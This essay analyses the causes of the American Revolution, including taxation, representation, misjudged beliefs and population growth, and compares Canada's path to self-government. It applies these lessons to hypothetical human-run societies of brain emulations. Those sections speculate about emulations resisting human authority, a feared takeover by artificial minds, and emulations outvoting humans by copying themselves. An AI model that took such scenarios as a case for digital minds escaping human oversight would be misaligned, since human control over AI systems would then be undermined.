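Britain and the colonies disagreed deeply about who could govern whom, yet they had got along for over a hundred years. In *Rationality, Inaccurate Mental Models, and Self-confirming Equilibrium*, De Figueiredo, Rakove and Weingast (2006) offer an explanation based on an idea from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others will do.

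In a Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, each player does what is best given what the others do, and each is right about how the others would act. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the players only have to be right about what they actually observe. They can be badly wrong about how someone would respond to a move that nobody makes, because nothing happens to correct them. The argument applies this idea to the empire.

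1. The two sides hold different beliefs about the rules. Ministers in London think Parliament may make any law for the colonies. Colonists think that their internal affairs belong to their assemblies.
2. For a long time, both beliefs lead to the same behaviour. Parliament regulates trade, which colonists accept, and has no pressing reason to tax them. Each side takes the other's conduct as a sign of agreement.
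3. A shock gives one side a reason to do something new. The Seven Years' War leaves Britain with a huge debt and an army to maintain in America.
4. Parliament taxes the colonists. Ministers think they are using an old power, and colonists think Parliament is seizing a new one.
5. The colonists resist in order to defend the rules as they understand them. Ministers do not recognise those rules, so they suspect a plot for independence and respond more harshly. Colonists take the harsh response as proof of a plot against their liberty.

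Some invented numbers show how step 3 works. Suppose ministers think there is a probability *q* that colonists would seriously resist a tax. If the colonists pay, Britain gains *T*. If they resist, Britain loses *C*. Taxing them looks worthwhile when

*(1 − q) × T > q × C*, which is the same as *q < T ÷ (T + C)*.

Suppose ministers put the chance of colonial resistance, *q*, at 10 per cent, and the gain from a tax the colonies accept, *T*, is 1. While Britain needs colonial help against France, a quarrel would do great harm, so let the loss from one, *C*, be 19. Ministers should then tax only if *q* is below 5 per cent, so they leave the colonies alone. After the French defeat, they think the loss would be only 4. The threshold rises to 20 per cent, and they impose the tax. If the true probability of resistance was 90 per cent all along, they have made a terrible mistake, but they would have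 had no warning of it in the previous century.

Step 5 depends on how people interpret evidence. London would have seen resistance to the Stamp Act whether the colonists wanted independence or only their old rights back. A minister who could not imagine anyone honestly believing in those rights would conclude that the colonists wanted independence. Greene's essay on the war describes both sides interpreting events according to what they already expected. British officials had suspected since the start of the century that the colonies would one day leave, and the resistance of 1765 seemed to confirm it. The colonists had just helped win the war and expected their privileges to grow, so they felt betrayed by measures that a less hopeful people might have put up with.

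### Was it really hidden?

The historical record fits some parts of this account better than others. Signs of the disagreement had been visible for decades. In the 1720s and 1730s, the Massachusetts assembly filled hundreds of pages of its journals with claims to the powers of the House of Commons. In 1757, the House of Commons censured Jamaica's assembly for its constitutional claims, and officials made sure the other colonies heard about it. That year, Stephen Hopkins, the elected governor of Rhode Island, reportedly said that the king and Parliament had "no more Right to make Laws for us than the Mohawks".

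The argument also divided people within Britain and within the colonies. Greene notes that George Grenville, the minister behind the Stamp Act, was unsure at first whether the act was constitutional, and William Pitt told Parliament that it had no right to tax the colonies. In *Confederal Union and Empire*, Pincus studies plans from 1754 for a union in which the colonies would have kept their own governments. He finds that British and American plans belonged to one partisan debate across the whole empire, and that they failed more because war broke out than because Britons and Americans wanted different empires.

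These facts fit poorly with step 1, but they are less of a problem for the model's most important claim, that each side misjudged what the other would do. London's predictions were poor. Lord Loudoun, who commanded British forces in America, concluded in the 1750s that colonists would always submit if officials stood firm. Many people in Britain thought the colonies were too jealous of one another to unite, and Benjamin Franklin had told them so. Franklin also misled the House of Commons in February 1766 by testifying that Americans objected only to internal taxes and would accept taxes on trade. According to the encyclopedia entry *Declaratory Act*, the historian Edmund Morgan called this a dangerous deception. So each side knew about the general disagreement but not how much the other would risk over it.

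The later years are harder for the model to explain. Lake objects that de Figueiredo and colleagues do not account for Britain's refusal to compromise once the disagreement was known. After 1766 each side had told the other what it believed, and they had nine more years to settle before the war. His own explanation, that neither could trust the other to keep a bargain, fits those years better. The two accounts are compatible, since a dispute can begin with a surprise and continue because the surprise has destroyed trust. In 1778 Parliament gave up taxing the colonies for revenue, which was most of what they had asked for in 1765, but by then they were no longer interested.

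### More self-government and no war

Britain had another chance to test these ideas in Canada. By the 1830s, Lower Canada (now southern Quebec) and Upper Canada (now southern Ontario) both had elected assemblies, but their governors answered to London and could choose officials whom the assemblies opposed. Lower Canada's assembly had refused for several years to fund officials' salaries. In March 1837 the British House of Commons resolved that the governor could spend the colony's revenue without the assembly's consent. Rebellion began in Lower Canada that November, and a smaller one followed in Upper Canada. British troops and local militia defeated both.

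The government sent Lord Durham to investigate, and he published his report in 1839. He wanted to unite the two provinces, partly to absorb the French-speaking population. He also recommended responsible government, under which the governor would have to choose ministers with majority support in the elected assembly and follow their advice on local matters. London would keep control of foreign relations, external trade, public land and the colony's form of government.

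Lord John Russell, the colonial secretary, raised much the same objection as Hutchinson had in 1773. He argued that a governor might receive instructions from the queen that conflicted with his ministers' advice. If he obeyed the queen, the government would not be responsible to the assembly, and if he obeyed his ministers, he would be an independent sovereign rather than a subordinate officer. Britain united the provinces but at first refused the rest.

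The British government changed its mind within a decade, and Nova Scotia and the united Province of Canada both received responsible government in 1848. The first test came the following year, when Canadian ministers proposed to compensate people who had lost property in the rebellion, possibly including some of the rebels. Lord Elgin, the governor, had doubts but signed the bill because the assembly had passed it. A crowd of English-speaking Conservatives burned down the parliament building in Montreal, but London supported Elgin. In 1859 Canada raised its tariff on manufactured goods, including British ones. When manufacturers in Sheffield protested, Canada's finance minister replied that Canadians would decide their own taxes even if ministers in London disapproved. London could have struck down the tariff law but let it stand.

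Neither government had settled the theoretical question of Parliament's authority over the colonies. Parliament kept its legal supremacy, and an act of 1865 confirmed that a British statute meant for a colony overrode the colony's own laws. But Parliament used this power less and less, and in 1931 the Statute of Westminster turned the custom into law, nearly reversing Parliament's 1766 claim that it could bind the American colonies "in all cases whatsoever". Future British acts would apply to a self-governing dominion, such as Canada, Australia or New Zealand, only if the dominion had requested and agreed to them.

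| | Responsible government | Statute of Westminster in force | Britain's last power to legislate ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1848 | 1931 | 1982 |
| Australia | 1855–1890, colony by colony | adopted 1942, backdated to 1939 | 1986 |
| New Zealand | 1856 | adopted 1947 | 1986 |

Under Lake's theory, a promise from Parliament should have been no more believable in 1848 than in 1774. It seems to have become believable through a series of small disputes in which London could have intervened but did not. Both governments also learned something from each dispute about how the other would behave, which is information the two sides in the model lack.

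Canada and the thirteen colonies differed in more than their degree of self-government. Canadians had a large and sometimes threatening neighbour to the south and wanted British protection. Britain was adopting free trade in the 1840s, so it had less reason to control colonial commerce. British ministers also knew what had happened in 1776. Comparing Canada with itself over time is better, because fewer other things changed. Canadians rebelled a few months after London overrode an assembly's control of money, and they did not revolt against British authority again once London had conceded that control. Massachusetts allows a similar comparison, but there self-government was reduced. Its colonists had been quarrelling peacefully with governors for generations when Parliament took away their elected council and restricted their town meetings in 1774, and within a year they were at war.

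Taking self-government away therefore looks more dangerous than granting it. People who lose a power they have used for years have a grievance, and they usually still have the leaders and habits that went with it. But granting self-government did not keep Canada, Australia and New Zealand under British rule. They also left, slowly and by agreement. According to *Whose Great War for Empire*, a Commonplace review of the historian Fred Anderson's work, Anderson argues that if Britain had been more cautious in the 1760s, it might have kept only a "hollow" empire whose authority depended on the colonists' consent, and it could have done little to protect Native Americans from them.

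### Who could govern a fast society?

In the fast case, humans would rule emulations in name only from the start. If human police took ten minutes to respond to a call, a week would have passed for the emulations. Emulations would therefore need their own police and courts, whatever the constitution said about who was in charge, and humans would have to supervise those officials with delays that felt like weeks or years to the emulations.

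Colonial governors had a similar job, and many of them gave up or sided with the people they were supposed to control. Belcher went to Massachusetts with orders to obtain a permanent salary but ended up arguing the assembly's case to London. An emulated official would live among other emulations and share their speed and many of their interests. Operators could fill such posts with new copies from a tested saved state, but each copy would be easy to mislead until it had learned the local politics.

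Somebody would also have to pay for the officials' hardware. If the emulations paid, they could put the same pressure on their judges as the assemblies put on governors. If humans paid, the officials would be more dependable, but emulations might see them as agents of a foreign power. According to Lake, colonists feared that Parliament would use its new taxes to pay governors and so free them from the assemblies. The fear was reasonable, since Charles Townshend's duties of 1767 were partly for that purpose.

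Humans would keep one strong power over emulations as long as they controlled electricity and buildings. But cutting off a whole data centre would punish everyone in it, and punishing a whole community can unite people who had little in common before. After some Bostonians destroyed the tea, Parliament punished the whole town by closing its harbour. Other colonies concluded that they might be next and sent delegates to Philadelphia.

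In the slow case, human courts and police could serve emulations too. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience a ten-minute police response as 50 minutes and a week-long trial as five weeks, which would be tolerable. The few emulations that existed could live under the same laws as their human neighbours. They would have less need for their own institutions, so fewer of them would have practice in running a government. They could still elect a committee to negotiate with their operator, and such a committee can grow into a government.

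### Would habits of autonomy hide a disagreement?

The fast case meets nearly all of the model's conditions. Humans would claim final authority over emulations but rarely use it, because they would be too slow to manage daily affairs and would have little reason to interfere while the money kept coming in. Emulations would settle their own disputes, set their own taxes and choose their own officials. They could think of this arrangement as their constitution, while humans could think of it as a convenience that they might withdraw at any time.

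Speed would make the misunderstanding worse, because custom gains force with age. Virginia's assembly was 147 years old when Parliament passed the Declaratory Act. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulated assembly would reach that age in under eight weeks. Human legislators might still describe the arrangement as a trial period, accurately by their own clocks, after emulations had lived under it for longer than any human lifetime. In the slow case, an assembly would take at least 29 years to become as old, but even a five-year pilot scheme could last 25 subjective years, long enough for emulations to plan their lives around it.

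A shock could then come from either side. Humans might, for example, ration computing during an electricity shortage or elect a government that wanted to tax emulations heavily. If the emulations refused to comply, humans would have to decide whether the emulations were defending an old arrangement or starting a takeover. They might quickly conclude it was a takeover, because many people already fear one by artificial minds, much as British officials had long expected the colonies to leave.

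Humans would have some advantages over Lord North's government. They could write down from the beginning which decisions emulations may make, which ones humans reserve for themselves, and how either side can change the terms. An operator could also run copies of an emulation through a staged tax or loss of autonomy to see how they reacted before anyone imposed a real one. The copies might guess that it was a test, though, and the other emulations might resent the experiment if they heard of it. Emulations couldn't use the same method to learn how humans would react, because nobody could copy the human electorate and test it.

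The Canadian approach would be to let emulations govern themselves early, reserve a few subjects, and use minor disputes to learn where each side would yield. In the fast case, the 83 years between Canada's first responsible ministry and the Statute of Westminster would pass for emulations in 30 days, and a human parliament might spend all 30 days debating the first concession. Britain gave up every subject that Durham had wanted to reserve. It could do so safely because Canadians controlled nothing that people in Britain needed to survive. Humans who lived on payments from emulations would take a much greater risk by giving up control over debts or electricity.

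## Why did a small tax start a revolution?

The dispute over who governed the colonies became a crisis when Parliament tried to tax them, although the taxes were small. Colonists paid far less tax than people in Britain, and would have even if they had accepted every tax Parliament proposed. A tax on emulations could look just as modest to the humans who voted for it.

### How much did people pay?

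| Place | Tax per person, 1765 | As a share of the British figure |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | $5.76 | 100% |
| Ireland | $1.47 | 26% |
| Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Maryland | $0.22 each | 4% |
| New York | $0.15 | 3% |
| Connecticut | $0.13 | 2% |
| Virginia | $0.10 | 2% |

These figures come from a San José State University page, and the blog Capital Freedom (2005) traces them to the historian R. R. Palmer. In contemporary money, the British figure was about 26 shillings and the Massachusetts figure about one. Colonial incomes averaged between $60 and $100 a year, so even in Massachusetts people paid less than 0.4 per cent of their income. In England, taxes took more than 11 per cent of national income, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group.

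The political economist Alvin Rabushka reached a similar result in his history of colonial taxation. He puts white colonists' taxes per head between 1764 and 1775 at about 4 per cent of the British level, in a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *American Independence and the Seeds of Big Government*. Counting enslaved people, who made up more than a fifth of the population, would lower the figure to a little over 3 per cent. AEI's *Capitalism and the American Revolution* cites a range of 2 to 4 per cent from historians working between the 1940s and the 1970s, though that range may include Palmer's own estimate.

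Thomas estimated that, besides taxes, belonging to the empire cost the colonists 42 cents a person in 1770, nearly twice what a person in Massachusetts paid in tax. But the two together were still only about a ninth of what a person in Britain paid in tax.

The colonies had kept taxes low partly by printing paper money, lending it to landowners, and using the interest to pay for government. Rabushka describes this in *A Tax Revolt, First and Foremost* and says that some colonies went as long as 38 years without a direct tax. Between 1770 and April 1775, every colony cut its taxes, and some passed no new ones.

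### The taxes Parliament tried

Britain came out of the Seven Years' War with debts equal to 140 per cent of its annual national product, and 45 per cent of its tax revenue went on servicing them. It was also keeping an army in America. In 1766 Josiah Tucker, an English clergyman writing in the voice of a London merchant, made the government's case by comparing tax burdens. Eight million people in Britain paid £8 million a year, he wrote, or 20 shillings each, while Parliament was asking two million colonists for £100,000, or one shilling each, and would spend the money in America.

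| Measure | What it did | Forecast revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp Act, 1765 | Taxed legal papers, newspapers, advertisements and almanacs | £60,000 a year | Parliament repealed it in 1766 |
| Townshend duties, 1767 | Taxed imported glass, lead, paint, paper and tea | About £40,000 a year | Parliament repealed all but the tea duty in 1770 |
| Tea Act, 1773 | Kept the tea duty but let the East India Company ship tea to America more cheaply | No new tax | Colonists destroyed the tea or turned it away |

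The Stamp Act would have paid for only about a fifth of the cost of governing and defending North America, according to the American Revolution Institute's *Stamp Act of 1765* (2026). The AEI essay's claim that it would easily have covered the cost of 10,000 soldiers is therefore doubtful. If the thirteen colonies had paid all of the tax, it would have averaged about seven pence a person, or 13 cents. That is very little compared with British taxes, but it would have raised the tax bill in Massachusetts by more than half and more than doubled it in Virginia. The tax also fell heavily on certain trades. A printer owed two shillings for each newspaper advertisement, as much as two people in Massachusetts paid in tax in a year.

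The Stamp Act raised almost nothing, because crowds frightened nearly all the stamp distributors into resigning before it took effect. Rabushka says the Stamp Act and the Townshend duties both cost more to carry out than they brought in. William Pitt warned Parliament that it was risking £2 million of trade for £100,000 of taxes it could not collect.

The Sugar Act of 1764 did raise considerable revenue. It cut the duty on foreign molasses to about what merchants had been paying customs officers in bribes, and though many merchants complained, they paid it. Officers collected the duty at the dock, and Parliament had taxed colonial trade for generations, so it looked less like a new power than the stamp tax did.

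In 1770 the cabinet kept one tax, a duty of three pence a pound on tea, mainly as proof of Parliament's right to tax the colonies. The Tea Act of 1773 would have made legal tea cheaper, even with the duty. Many colonists saw the low price as bait, since anyone who bought the tea would be accepting the tax. The 92,000 pounds of tea that Bostonians threw into the harbour that December would have yielded only £1,150 in duty.

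### Why the low rate did not satisfy the colonists

Colonists worried about what Parliament could do next if they paid. Suppose a colonist thought accepting the stamp tax carried a 5 per cent chance that Parliament would later raise American taxes to the British level. That would cost an extra 25 shillings, or 300 pence, a year. Five per cent of 300 pence is 15 pence, twice the stamp tax. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cautious person might fight a tax that was easy to afford. Edmund Burke made a similar point to the Commons in 1774. He recalled John Hampden, an English landowner who in the 1630s refused to pay the king a tax of 20 shillings. Hampden could spare the money, but he thought paying it on the king's terms would make him a slave.

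The colonists also had good reason to expect that Parliament would go further. Its members answered to voters in Britain, and taxing America reduced the amount they had to raise from those voters. Members of Virginia's assembly, by contrast, had to pay the taxes they imposed on Virginians. Patrick Henry used this argument in the resolutions he offered to the assembly on 29 May 1765. In the fifth and most daring, he claimed that only the assembly could tax Virginians. According to the American Institute for Economic Research, the assembly passed all five the next day but struck the fifth from its records the day after that, once Henry had left town.

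The new taxes threatened jury trial as well as the assemblies' control of officials' pay. Colonists considered trial by jury a basic English right, but people accused of evading the stamp tax would have faced courts without juries.

Historians disagree about whether tax or representation mattered more. Rabushka calls the Revolution a tax revolt, and points out that colonists often dodged or delayed even the light taxes of their own assemblies. The NBER paper *1776 Was More About Representation Than Taxation* argues for representation. By Rabushka's own account, Americans paid perhaps three times as much tax after independence as they had under British rule, which supports the second view. But the two motives are hard to separate, because colonists valued their assemblies partly for keeping taxes low, and a legislature they did not elect had less reason to do so.

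### The British reply

Defenders of the taxes said that Parliament already represented the colonists. Thomas Whately, who helped draft the Stamp Act, argued in 1765 that about nine-tenths of the people in Britain had no vote either. Manchester and Birmingham paid Parliament's taxes but sent no members to it. He believed that each member spoke for all British subjects, not just the voters who had chosen him, an idea known as virtual representation.

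The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany answered this argument the same year. A voteless weaver in Manchester paid the same taxes as voters nearby, so a member of Parliament who overtaxed the weaver would also hurt his own supporters. A tax that applied only in America hurt no English voter and might even lower English taxes. Dulany accepted that one person can represent another without an election, but only when both would suffer from the same bad decision. His seems to me the better argument.

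The claim that colonists should help pay for their own defence was stronger. BAAS (1983), a pamphlet of the British Association for American Studies, describes a school of historians who thought the British request was reasonable because nobody had gained more than the colonists from the victory over France. Colonists replied that they had paid for many of their own soldiers. Franklin added that they already paid British taxes indirectly, because the price of British goods included the taxes of the people who made them. But Britain's costs were real, and the colonial assemblies had never found a reliable way to divide them among themselves.

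Samuel Johnson went further in 1775 and argued that colonists held their land and charters by a grant from the crown and so lived on its terms. The Whigs replied, according to Liberty Fund's *Taxation and the Free Society*, that a revolt provoked by coercion would cost Britain far more than the taxes could bring in. The eight years of war that followed proved them right.

### Why not give the colonists seats in Parliament?

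Some people at the time thought the obvious solution was for the colonists to pay a share of the empire's costs and elect members to the House of Commons. Thomas Pownall, a former governor of Massachusetts, supported such a plan.

The economists Galiani and Torrens (2019), in *Why not taxation and representation?*, ask why Britain never offered it. They answer with a model in which the British do not act as one. A landed elite controls the government, and an opposition wants a more democratic system. The argument runs like this:

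1. Britain and the colonies could both gain from a bargain in which the colonists paid taxes in return for seats.
2. American members would then vote on everything, including who should have the vote in Britain.
3. They might join the British opposition and take power away from the landed elite.
4. American leaders could promise not to do this, but nobody could hold them to the promise once they had their seats.
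5. The elite therefore refuses to offer seats, even if most people in Britain would be better off with the bargain.

The House of Commons had 558 members. Suppose 310 of them supported the government and 248 the opposition, giving the government a majority of 62. If 80 American members arrived and all joined the opposition, it would have 328 votes and the government would fall.

The elite then has to compare two risks. Let *p* be the chance that American members bring it down and *L* its loss if they do. Let *r* be the chance that refusing seats leads to war and *W* what a war would cost the elite. It refuses when

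*p × L > r × W*.

If *p* is one-half, *L* is 100, *r* is one-fifth and *W* is 150, offering seats costs the elite 50 on average and refusing costs it 30, so it refuses. A shopkeeper with no vote would lose nothing from reform and would prefer the offer. The elite would also prefer to offer seats if it knew that the chance of war was really one-half, because refusing would then cost it 75 on average. The elite's selfishness and its poor prediction of how colonists would react both make war more likely.

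Some evidence suggests that Americans would have sided with British radicals. In 1769 South Carolina's assembly sent £1,500 to the supporters of John Wilkes, whom the Commons had expelled and reformers treated as a hero. But Scotland's members, who had held 45 seats since 1707, usually supported whatever government was in office because ministers rewarded them with jobs. American members would have been harder to win over with jobs, since many more Americans than Scots could vote, but rich planters might have got on well with English landowners.

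The model also leaves out that most colonial leaders did not want seats in the Commons. In October 1765 delegates from nine colonies met in New York and declared that the colonies could not be represented there because of their "local circumstances". A few dozen colonial members could not have stopped a tax, and their presence would have made it look legitimate. Galiani and Torrens explain why British leaders disliked the idea of offering seats, but the colonies might well have rejected an offer.

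### Adam Smith's plan

Adam Smith proposed in *The Wealth of Nations*, published in March 1776, that colonists pay the same taxes as people in Britain, enjoy the same freedom of trade, and elect members to Parliament in proportion to the taxes they paid. He thought this would also give ambitious colonists a better alternative to leading a rebellion, because they could compete for the great prizes of British politics instead of the small ones in their own colonies.

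Smith reported two forms of the fear that Galiani and Torrens describe. Some people in Britain feared that American members of Parliament would strengthen democracy, and others feared that the crown would buy them and become too powerful. He replied that new members would bring new tax revenue, so the government's means of managing Parliament would grow as fast as the number of members it had to manage.

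The number of American seats in Parliament would have depended on the tax rate. On Tucker's figures, if the colonists had paid £100,000 to Britain's £8 million, they would have earned about seven seats, too few to worry anyone. At the British rate of 20 shillings a head, they would have paid £2 million and earned about 140.

That number would have grown. Smith expected American taxes to overtake British ones in perhaps little more than a century, and he thought the seat of the empire would then naturally move to America. He offered this as a comfort to colonists who disliked being far from the capital, but British readers were less likely to welcome being governed from across the Atlantic.

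Smith's rule would reach the same point much sooner with emulations in the fast case. Suppose emulations began by paying 1 per cent of all taxes, their payments doubled every month, and human payments stayed level. Within seven months, they would pay more than half of all taxes and so hold more than half of the seats.

### Taxing emulations

Hanson proposed taxing uploads and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose from their arrival. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax than without it, but still faster than in a world without uploads. He also admitted that governments often fail to identify the losers. He warned against heavy taxes but gave no figure for them.

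The American case suggests that this warning is too narrow, because Parliament's taxes were light and still led to war. A tax on emulations to compensate humans would also be worse than the Stamp Act in one way, because it would pay for somebody else's comfort. Britain promised to spend the stamp revenue in America, on troops that were supposed to protect the colonists who paid the tax.

The tax could be extremely low. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a division in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They argue that humans might find this nearly as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. After two years at Hanson's growth rate of one doubling a month, 0.01 per cent of the economy would be about 1,700 times the whole world's output today. Even Virginians,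 the most lightly taxed colonists in Palmer's table, paid at least ten times as large a share of their income. Such a world could easily raise enough money for humans, but it would be hard to get emulations to agree that humans had a right to it.

A flat tax on each copy would hurt more than a tiny tax on income, because a copy that earned just enough to live on could not pay it. By Hanson's reasoning about wages, the pain should be temporary. Fewer new copies would be worth making, so wages would rise until they covered the tax. The cost would then pass to the firms that hired emulations, and humans would own many of those firms. But if the adjustment took a calendar week, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 19 years of it.

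In the slow case, there would be almost nothing to tax, because emulations would cost far more to run than they earned. A government that subsidised them would probably not also tax them.

### Votes for copies

If emulations could vote on the taxes they paid, they would not have the colonists' main complaint. But an emulation that can be copied can create more voters. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of minds.

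In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, ten have become emulations and left no biological original behind. The town votes on a tax on emulations to support humans. Of the 90 humans, 60 vote for the tax and 30 against. All ten emulations vote against it, so it passes by 60 votes to 40. Then one of the emulations makes 50 copies of herself, who all agree with her.

| Voting rule | For | Against | Result |
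|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 60 | 90 | Fails |
| No votes for emulations | 60 | 30 | Passes |
| One vote for each original person, shared among copies | 60 | 40 | Passes |
| Copying limited to one copy per emulation, and all ten make one | 60 | 50 | Passes |
| Copies made without permission cannot vote, and all 50 lacked it | 60 | 40 | Passes |

With one vote each, 21 copies would have been enough to defeat the tax. The same majority could also decide what humans owned. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would give a large digital majority control over property law and welfare payments. If the town had $9,000 a week for a basic income, it could pay 90 humans $100 each. If 910 emulations had an equal claim, everyone would get $9, which might be enough for an emulation to live on but not a human.

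Denying emulations the vote protects humans completely but gives emulations the same complaint the colonists had. In the town, 90 humans would be taxing 60 emulations who had no say. The essay *3. Uploading* warns that emulations would be angry about this, as any human would be. It also predicts that people who planned to become emulations would campaign for emulation rights while they were still biological and could vote. The colonists had friends in Parliament, but very few British voters expected to become colonists. One reader replied that troublemakers could simply be powered down. That might stop a revolt, but anyone who relied on it would have given up on the loyalty that made emulations attractive.

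The essay proposes the third rule in the table, under which each person who was once biological keeps one vote and shares it with any copies. If the copying emulation and her 50 copies split 30 for the tax and 21 against, they would add about 0.59 of a vote for it and 0.41 against. Nobody would gain voting power by making copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar. They argue that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change the constitution to stop people from winning elections by making voters, so the rule need not be a prejudice against software.

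This works well in a town where ten people in a hundred are emulations. In the fast case, if three billion emulations descended from 300 people, they would share 300 votes, one for every ten million of them, against billions of human votes. They would be legally represented but about as powerless as if they had no vote.

Whately could have defended this arrangement. If the original person were still alive, they might cast the family's vote. A copy starts with the original's values, so the two would agree on much more than a Boston merchant and the member of Parliament for a Cornish village did. Hanson noted that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature. But Dulany's objection still applies, because a biological original would not pay the tax on copies and might receive some of the money.

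Emulations can keep equal votes if copying is limited, but the limit has to cover the total number of emulations. If every emulation in the town, including new copies, could make one copy a year, there would be 20 emulations after one year and 40 after two, and they would then win by 70 to 60. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, and also a bond requiring anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money to support it. The bond would protect the welfare budget, but somebody rich enough could still buy an election by paying for enough copies. A strict quota would give up much of the growth that makes emulations worth having in Hanson's scenario, and countries with looser quotas would grow faster.

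Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies mass-produced illegally. This removes the reason to make them, but the copies had no part in the crime and would still live in the town without a vote. They also say that how a mind came to exist should not affect its moral status. They treat the limit as a practical exception, since two people can matter equally and still have different legal rights.

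A version of Joseph Galloway's plan would give each group its own chamber and require both to approve a tax. The humans would vote 60 to 30 for the tax and the emulations 60 to 0 against it, so it would fail. Emulations would have what the colonists had asked for, and they could not take over the human chamber by copying themselves. But humans would get no money, and one family would hold 51 of the emulations' 60 votes.

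Humans would not all want the same rule. If emulations could vote, the 30 humans in the town who opposed the tax would gain 60 allies, and the other 60 humans would lose their majority. Galiani and Torrens describe the same conflict, but it might end differently here, because parties have often extended the vote to people they expected to support them. If emulations promised to leave human pensions alone, that promise would also be no easier to enforce than one from American members of Parliament would have been.

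Bostrom and Shulman discuss a way, unavailable in 1774, to make such promises binding. Two sides that distrust each other could create artificial minds whose only purpose is to enforce a treaty, and copy them exactly so that they never change. If one side is more skilled, the other could design the enforcers and the skilled side could check them for tricks. In a treaty between humans and fast emulations, humans would have to be the designers, since emulations could hide a flaw that humans would never find. The method fails if the less skilled side cannot build a good enough enforcer.

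In the slow case, giving each emulation one vote would be safe in any national election, because millions of human voters would far outnumber a few thousand emulations. The emulations could still outvote the residents of the small town where their data centre stood.

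## Did growing numbers and the defeat of France matter?

People can resent their rulers for generations without rebelling, because they expect to lose or are afraid of having to defend themselves alone. Whether they rebel therefore depends on the balance of power as well as on grievances over taxes or self-government. That balance shifted a long way in the American colonists' favour during the eighteenth century. Their population grew about tenfold between 1700 and 1775, and France, the neighbour they had most needed British help against, gave up Canada in 1763.

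### How fast the colonies grew

| | Thirteen colonies | Great Britain | Britons per colonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 251,000 | about 7.0 million | 28 |
| 1750 | 1,171,000 | about 7.5 million | 6 |
| 1775 | about 2.5 million | about 8 million | 3 |

The colonial figures for 1700 and 1750 are from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Colonial and Pre-Federal Statistics*, which Lumen Learning reprints. The British figures for those years add the 1.1 to 1.3 million Scots given in Our American Revolution's *The Population of England and Europe* to the totals in Seattle Central College's *Population of England and Wales*. Both figures for 1775 are from Bellesiles's encyclopedia entry *Populations of Great Britain and America*. The colonial totals include enslaved people, about a fifth of the population in 1775, but not Native Americans. Births accounted for about three-quarters of the eighteenth-century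 growth and immigration for the rest, according to Macmillan's *A Growing Population and Expanding Economy in British North America*.

Benjamin Franklin explained the growth in 1751, in *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, etc*. Land was so cheap in America that a labourer could soon save enough to buy a farm, so people married young. Franklin estimated that an American marriage produced eight children, against four in Europe, and that four of the eight lived to marry, at about the age of 20. Each couple would therefore leave four married children, and the population would at least double every 20 years. Allowing 25 years per doubling for a longer forecast, he concluded that the million English people then in America would grow to outnumber the people of England within a century.

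He was slightly off about the growth rate, but his prediction of the result was correct. The table implies that the population doubled about every 23 years. England's population took roughly a century to double even during its rapid growth between 1541 and 1651, according to *What was the size of the English population before the first census* (Oeppen, 2024). The United States had 23.2 million people in 1850, compared with 17.9 million in England and Wales in 1851, though the United States had by then spread across the continent and taken in many immigrants.

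Franklin presented all this in 1751 as good news for the empire, which would gain sailors and customers. In 1767 he warned that America, unlike Scotland and Ireland, had room to outgrow England. It would become "populous and mighty", able to shake off any shackles and perhaps put them on whoever had imposed them. He still thought Britain could govern the Americans for ages if it treated them kindly. The National Humanities Center's *Remarks on the prospect of the colonies' independence, 1705-1767* includes this passage and Jeremiah Dummer's joke of 1721 that guarding the colonies against revolt was like posting two royal guards beside a cradle, in case the baby got up and cut its father's throat.

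In 1775 the colonies still had far fewer people than Britain. Using the standard rule that a tenth of a population could bear arms, Bellesiles gives Britain about 800,000 potential soldiers and the free colonists about 200,000. But Britain could not use most of these men against the colonists. Lord Shelburne complained that 300,000 Englishmen had joined the armies in the Seven Years' War, while the government could raise only 30,000 men, some of them German, against the Americans. The colonists only needed to be too numerous for an army of that size to control, and they reached that point with a third of Britain's population.

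### When a colony costs more than it brings in

Grossman and Iyigun (1997), in *Population Increase and the End of Colonialism*, offer a model of how population growth can make a colony not worth keeping. It concerns colonies with a large indigenous workforce, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The colony's people divide their time between productive work and subversion. The title of an earlier version, *Population Increase, Extralegal Appropriation, and the End of Colonialism* (1993), suggests how subversion pays: people take wealth outside the law.
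2. Population growth raises the return to subversion. More workers on the same land would normally mean lower wages and higher profits for the owners, so there is less to earn and more to take.
3. People shift time from work to subversion, which reduces what the homeland gets from the colony.
4. Eventually the colony becomes a net burden on the homeland's government, which then has a reason to leave.

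A larger colony can be worth less to its homeland. As an invented example, suppose each worker adds 1 unit of value to the homeland when working and subtracts 3 when subverting it.

| Workers | Share in subversion | Gain from work | Cost of subversion | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 200 | 20% | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| 300 | 30% | 210 | 270 | −60 |

The model also implies less subversion where one employer dominates the labour market. That employer bears the whole loss from unrest and so has a strong reason to prevent it, while a small firm would bear only a fraction of it.

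The thirteen colonies fit this model badly. Most free colonists worked for themselves or for each other, and Franklin expected wages to stay high until settlers had filled the continent, which he thought would take ages. Emulations in Hanson's scenario fit it much better, because copying would push their wages down to the cost of staying alive while humans collected the returns on hardware. In the slow case, a single patron would probably pay for all the emulations in a data centre. Under the model, that patron would have good reason to keep them content.

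### Did fear of France keep the colonies loyal?

Several people predicted before 1763 that the colonies would be harder to hold without a French Canada. *Making American Independence in Canada* (MacLeod 2024) quotes James Logan, the chief justice of Pennsylvania, writing in 1732 that the colonies could not rebel while Canada was so near. In 1760 James Murray, the British commandant of captured Quebec, told a French officer that Britain would be wise to give Canada back to France, because New England needed something to restrain it.

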